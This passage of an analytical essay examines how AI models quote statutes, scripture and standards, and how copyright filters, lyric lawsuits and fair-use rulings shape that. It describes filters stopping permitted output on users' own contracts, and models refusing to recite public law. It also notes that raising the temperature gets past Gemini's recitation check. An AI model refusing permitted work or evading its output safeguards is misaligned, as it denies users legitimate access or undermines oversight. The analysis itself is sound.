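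Insertion and constrained decoding make it harder to fit a quotation into a sentence. A lawyer might write that a portion of the judgment "shall be applied to satisfy" the fees, using five words from the middle of a provision. Anthropic's feature would supply the whole sentence, and a prefix tree would make the model start at the beginning. An FM-index allows the five words but not a bracketed change in capitalization or an ellipsis, unless the developer adds rules for them. Checking affects the writing least because the model writes normally and the software intervenes only when a quotation fails the check. A legal assistant could therefore insert whole provisions as separate blocks and use an exact-match check for short phrases in its own sentences.

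## Copyright filters and texts that anyone may quote

Even a model that has the right wording may not give it to the user, because developers suppress long verbatim passages, mainly to avoid copyright liability. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists protecting OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm" as one goal.

### The lyrics cases

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, in its suit against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics almost verbatim on request. The court found that both the outputs and the lyrics memorized in GPT-4 and GPT-4o were unlawful copies. European law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that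 it doesn't cover training that results in memorization. It held OpenAI liable even though users typed the requests. Hitz's *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* (2026) gives the rule as operators being liable for full lyrics that simple prompts produce.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, disclose its revenue from them and compensate GEMA, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). Each breach could cost up to €250,000. The court rejected only GEMA's claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights. A near-verbatim passage can therefore infringe copyright even if it is too inaccurate to quote.

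The ruling isn't final. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory points to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, that should let the EU's Court of Justice clarify the underlying law.

In July 2026, the same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in another case brought by GEMA. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but is still a copy. The article says the ruling directly contradicts *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in which the High Court in London held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy. The evidence may partly explain the different rulings. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* notes that GEMA could show nearly identical outputs,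 while Getty apparently couldn't.

American courts haven't settled whether training a model on lyrics, or outputting them, infringes copyright. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over 499 songs and have asked the court to rule that both do, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that training on lyrics is fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying, and that users cause any lyric outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). At a hearing in October, Judge Eumi Lee seemed open to the fair use defence, even for "mash-up" lyrics, as Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The case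 tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed no opinion yet.

A developer's work on filters can also be used against it in court. The publishers argued that Anthropic knew about specific infringements because it had collected users' prompts and Claude's outputs while improving its lyric filters. Lee found this argument strong enough to let the claims proceed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. Removing the filters would hardly be safer, and Anthropic had already agreed in January 2025 to keep them, according to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*.

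### How developers suppress text

Developers can train a model to decline requests for protected text, or instruct it to do so in the system message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published on 1 September, instructs Claude not to reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude has to rely on its own knowledge of the date and decline when unsure. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic added the rule within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing it, and doubts that this was a coincidence.

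The rule doesn't mention statutes or scripture. Read literally, it allows Claude to quote Psalm 23 in the King James Version, a poem from 1611, but not Romans 6, which is prose from a book. Anthropic probably didn't intend that, and Claude may well quote Romans anyway.

The other method is output matching, in which software compares what the model writes with a collection of protected text. Microsoft offers developers such a service. It flags more than 11 words of a song's lyrics or more than 200 characters of a news article, but exempts songs and news in the public domain. Its other text categories are recipes and pages from the medical site WebMD, so the service shouldn't normally affect statutes or scripture. A match could still occur if a newspaper had printed the same passage. The First Amendment, for example, has about 270 characters, and many newspapers have quoted it in full.

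Google's Gemini API, the service through which developers use its models, stops generating text when the output resembles certain existing data, and reports the reason as "RECITATION". Google's *Troubleshooting guide* advises developers who encounter this to make the prompt as unique as possible and raise the temperature. The temperature, *T*, is a number by which the software divides each token's score, *s*, before converting the scores to probabilities:

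$$P(\text{token } i)=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes a model more likely to choose less probable tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the correct token has a probability of 0.98 at each of 50 steps, and a single alternative has the remaining 0.02. The model will reproduce the whole passage about 36% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it will do so about 98% of the time. Google's advice may suit someone who wants an original summary, but for a fixed text it avoids the filter by making a misquotation more likely.

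Neither method deletes memorized text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that training models to decline hides the text without removing it from the weights. Hiding it may satisfy a rights holder who objects only to what users see, but it doesn't address the Munich court's finding that the memorized lyrics are themselves a copy.

### What happens to text the user may copy

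Developers on Google's forums report that the recitation stop has interrupted work on documents they had the right to use. In June 2026, Daniel reported in *finishReason* that it kept cutting off a legal assistant that analysed users' own contracts, leases and court reports. In one case, the model stopped after writing 347 tokens in response to an input of about 256,000 tokens. In 2024, Martin_Phee reported in *RECITATION just started out the blue* that the errors became frequent after 24,000 public PDFs from the US Food and Drug Administration's website had been processed. Google's software named an unrelated patent application as the source of the text.

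Having permission to reproduce a text doesn't seem to prevent the filter from stopping the output. *Encountering the finishReason* is a developer's account of extracting text from documents with full legal rights to do so. The developer stated those rights in the prompt, but the stops continued. In Halas's *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a website owner asked how to translate pages from their own site and was told there was no way to bypass the check.

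People post on these forums because something has gone wrong, so we can't estimate from their reports how often it happens. None of the reports involves a request to quote a statute or a verse, but matching software that can't recognize a user's own lease is unlikely to be much better at recognizing a public law. Refusals are a separate problem. DeepSeek-R1, for example, refused to recite some Chinese statutes.

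In most of these cases the model had the text in its input, so supplying an official copy doesn't necessarily avoid the filter. Inserting the text by reference should avoid the filter, because the model never writes out the passage. Interruptions also do more harm in legal texts than in most writing, because a provision that ends early may be missing an exception.

### Who may copy what

In the United States, anyone may copy the law. Federal statutes have no copyright, and under the government edicts doctrine, neither does anything that judges or legislators write as part of their official duties. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the annotations in Georgia's official code, which summarize court decisions and don't have the force of law. Georgia claimed copyright in the annotations, but the Court held by five votes to four that anyone may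 copy them because the legislature was legally their author.

Technical standards are harder because private organizations write them and legislatures then make them binding by naming them in a law. The main recent case concerns UpCodes, a company that posts building codes online, and ASTM, a nonprofit that funds its work by selling standards. UpCodes published ten ASTM standards that the 2018 International Building Code incorporates and that Philadelphia, among others, has adopted as law. In April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that publishing them was probably fair use.

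The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* sets out the court's reasoning on the four questions that decide fair use:

- **Purpose.** UpCodes copied the standards to tell people what the law is, while ASTM writes them to improve industry practice.
- **Type of work.** Standards are factual, and incorporation into law weakens their protection further.
- **Amount copied.** UpCodes copied them in full, but people have to read all of a standard to comply with it.
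- **Harm to the market.** The evidence was unclear, partly because ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards and UpCodes posts only the versions in force as law.

The first three fair use factors favoured UpCodes. But the court was only deciding whether to stop UpCodes from publishing while the case continued, so ASTM could still win with better evidence of lost sales. In 2023, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org in a similar case, though the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that the ruling covered only non-commercial posting.

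These rulings offer only limited protection for a chatbot. The law firm Reed Smith warns that the UpCodes decision is no "green light for AI training". A model reciting from memory also can't reliably keep to the adopted edition, and keeping to it was central to the case for UpCodes.

Companies can follow the European Union's harmonised standards to show that a product meets EU safety law. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that these standards are part of EU law. It also held that the public interest required the European Commission to release the four standards, mostly on toy safety, that Public.Resource.Org and another group had requested. The ruling was about access to documents and didn't establish that anyone who obtains a standard may republish it, or that a model may reproduce it.

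Publishers own most modern Bible translations but usually allow generous quotation. The publisher of the New International Version lets people quote up to 500 verses without asking, as long as the verses don't make up a complete book of the Bible or a quarter or more of the work that quotes them. The 23 verses of Romans 6 meet the first condition, but the 21 verses of Obadiah don't, because they are the whole book. It is unclear whether each chatbot answer counts as a separate work. If it does, an answer consisting only of one verse fails the second condition.

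### Exact law and the cost of writing it

The public's argument for access to exact wording is strongest for law, which people need verbatim in a way they don't need a pop song. They have to obey a building code whether or not they have bought it, and they can't tell from a paraphrase whether a stair is legal.

Standards bodies reply that new editions need funding. The Third Circuit accepted that the public would suffer if lost sales discouraged ASTM from updating its standards, but it had no figures for how much revenue comes from standards that have become law. Mass Law Blog argues that courts have underestimated this economic harm. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that the court confused UpCodes' mission with its use of the standards, which was to publish near-identical copies.

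These objections have some force for current editions that no law has adopted, since engineers buy them for the latest guidance. They are weaker for an old edition that is still binding in Philadelphia. But even there, the public needs the right text, and an official online copy serves that need much better than a model quoting from memory. The argument for free access to law therefore mainly supports letting software display the text, and only secondarily letting models recite it.

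### Would a list of free texts help?

One compromise is a list of texts that anyone may quote, which the filter would check before stopping the model. Each entry would need more than the text's title. The developer in *Encountering the finishReason* asked Google for a similar way to exempt particular websites or types of content.

| Text | May anyone quote it at length? | What the entry must specify |
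|---|---|---|
| US federal statute | Yes | Date of the version |
| ASTM standard that a law incorporates | Probably, in the US | Edition, and where it is law |
| Newer edition that no law incorporates | No | Nothing, as it stays off the list |
| EU harmonised standard | Unsettled | Whether the right of access includes republication |
| King James Bible | Yes in the US, but the Crown controls printing in the UK | Country |
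| New International Version | Within the publisher's limits | Number of verses, and their share of the work |

The same words can also appear in both free and protected works. Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* is under copyright but quotes Deuteronomy from the King James Version, so a filter built only from Coates's book could block the Bible passage. Giving the list priority over such matches works well for scripture, but successive editions of a standard probably share many sentences, so a filter that allowed the edition that is law would also allow much of the edition ASTM sells.

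If the list contained full texts instead of only titles, it could also improve accuracy. The filter could allow exact quotations of a listed text and block those with a changed word, the opposite of what a simple copyright filter does. Like any checker, it would need up-to-date texts.

A public list can't cover contracts, leases or a company's own web pages, which account for most of the complaints on Google's forums. Those need a separate exemption for text the user supplies. A user could easily abuse this exemption by pasting in a pirated novel and asking for it back, but they would only get text they already had.

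For statutes, judgments and old translations, a list of texts that anyone may quote would remove most of the conflict with copyright filters, since hardly any rights holders object to their quotation. The list would help little with modern translations and paid standards, because someone has to settle who may copy them before they can be added. A developer who wants to quote those at length needs a licence, which could come with an authorized copy of the text. Software could then insert the wording from that copy without relying on the model's memory.
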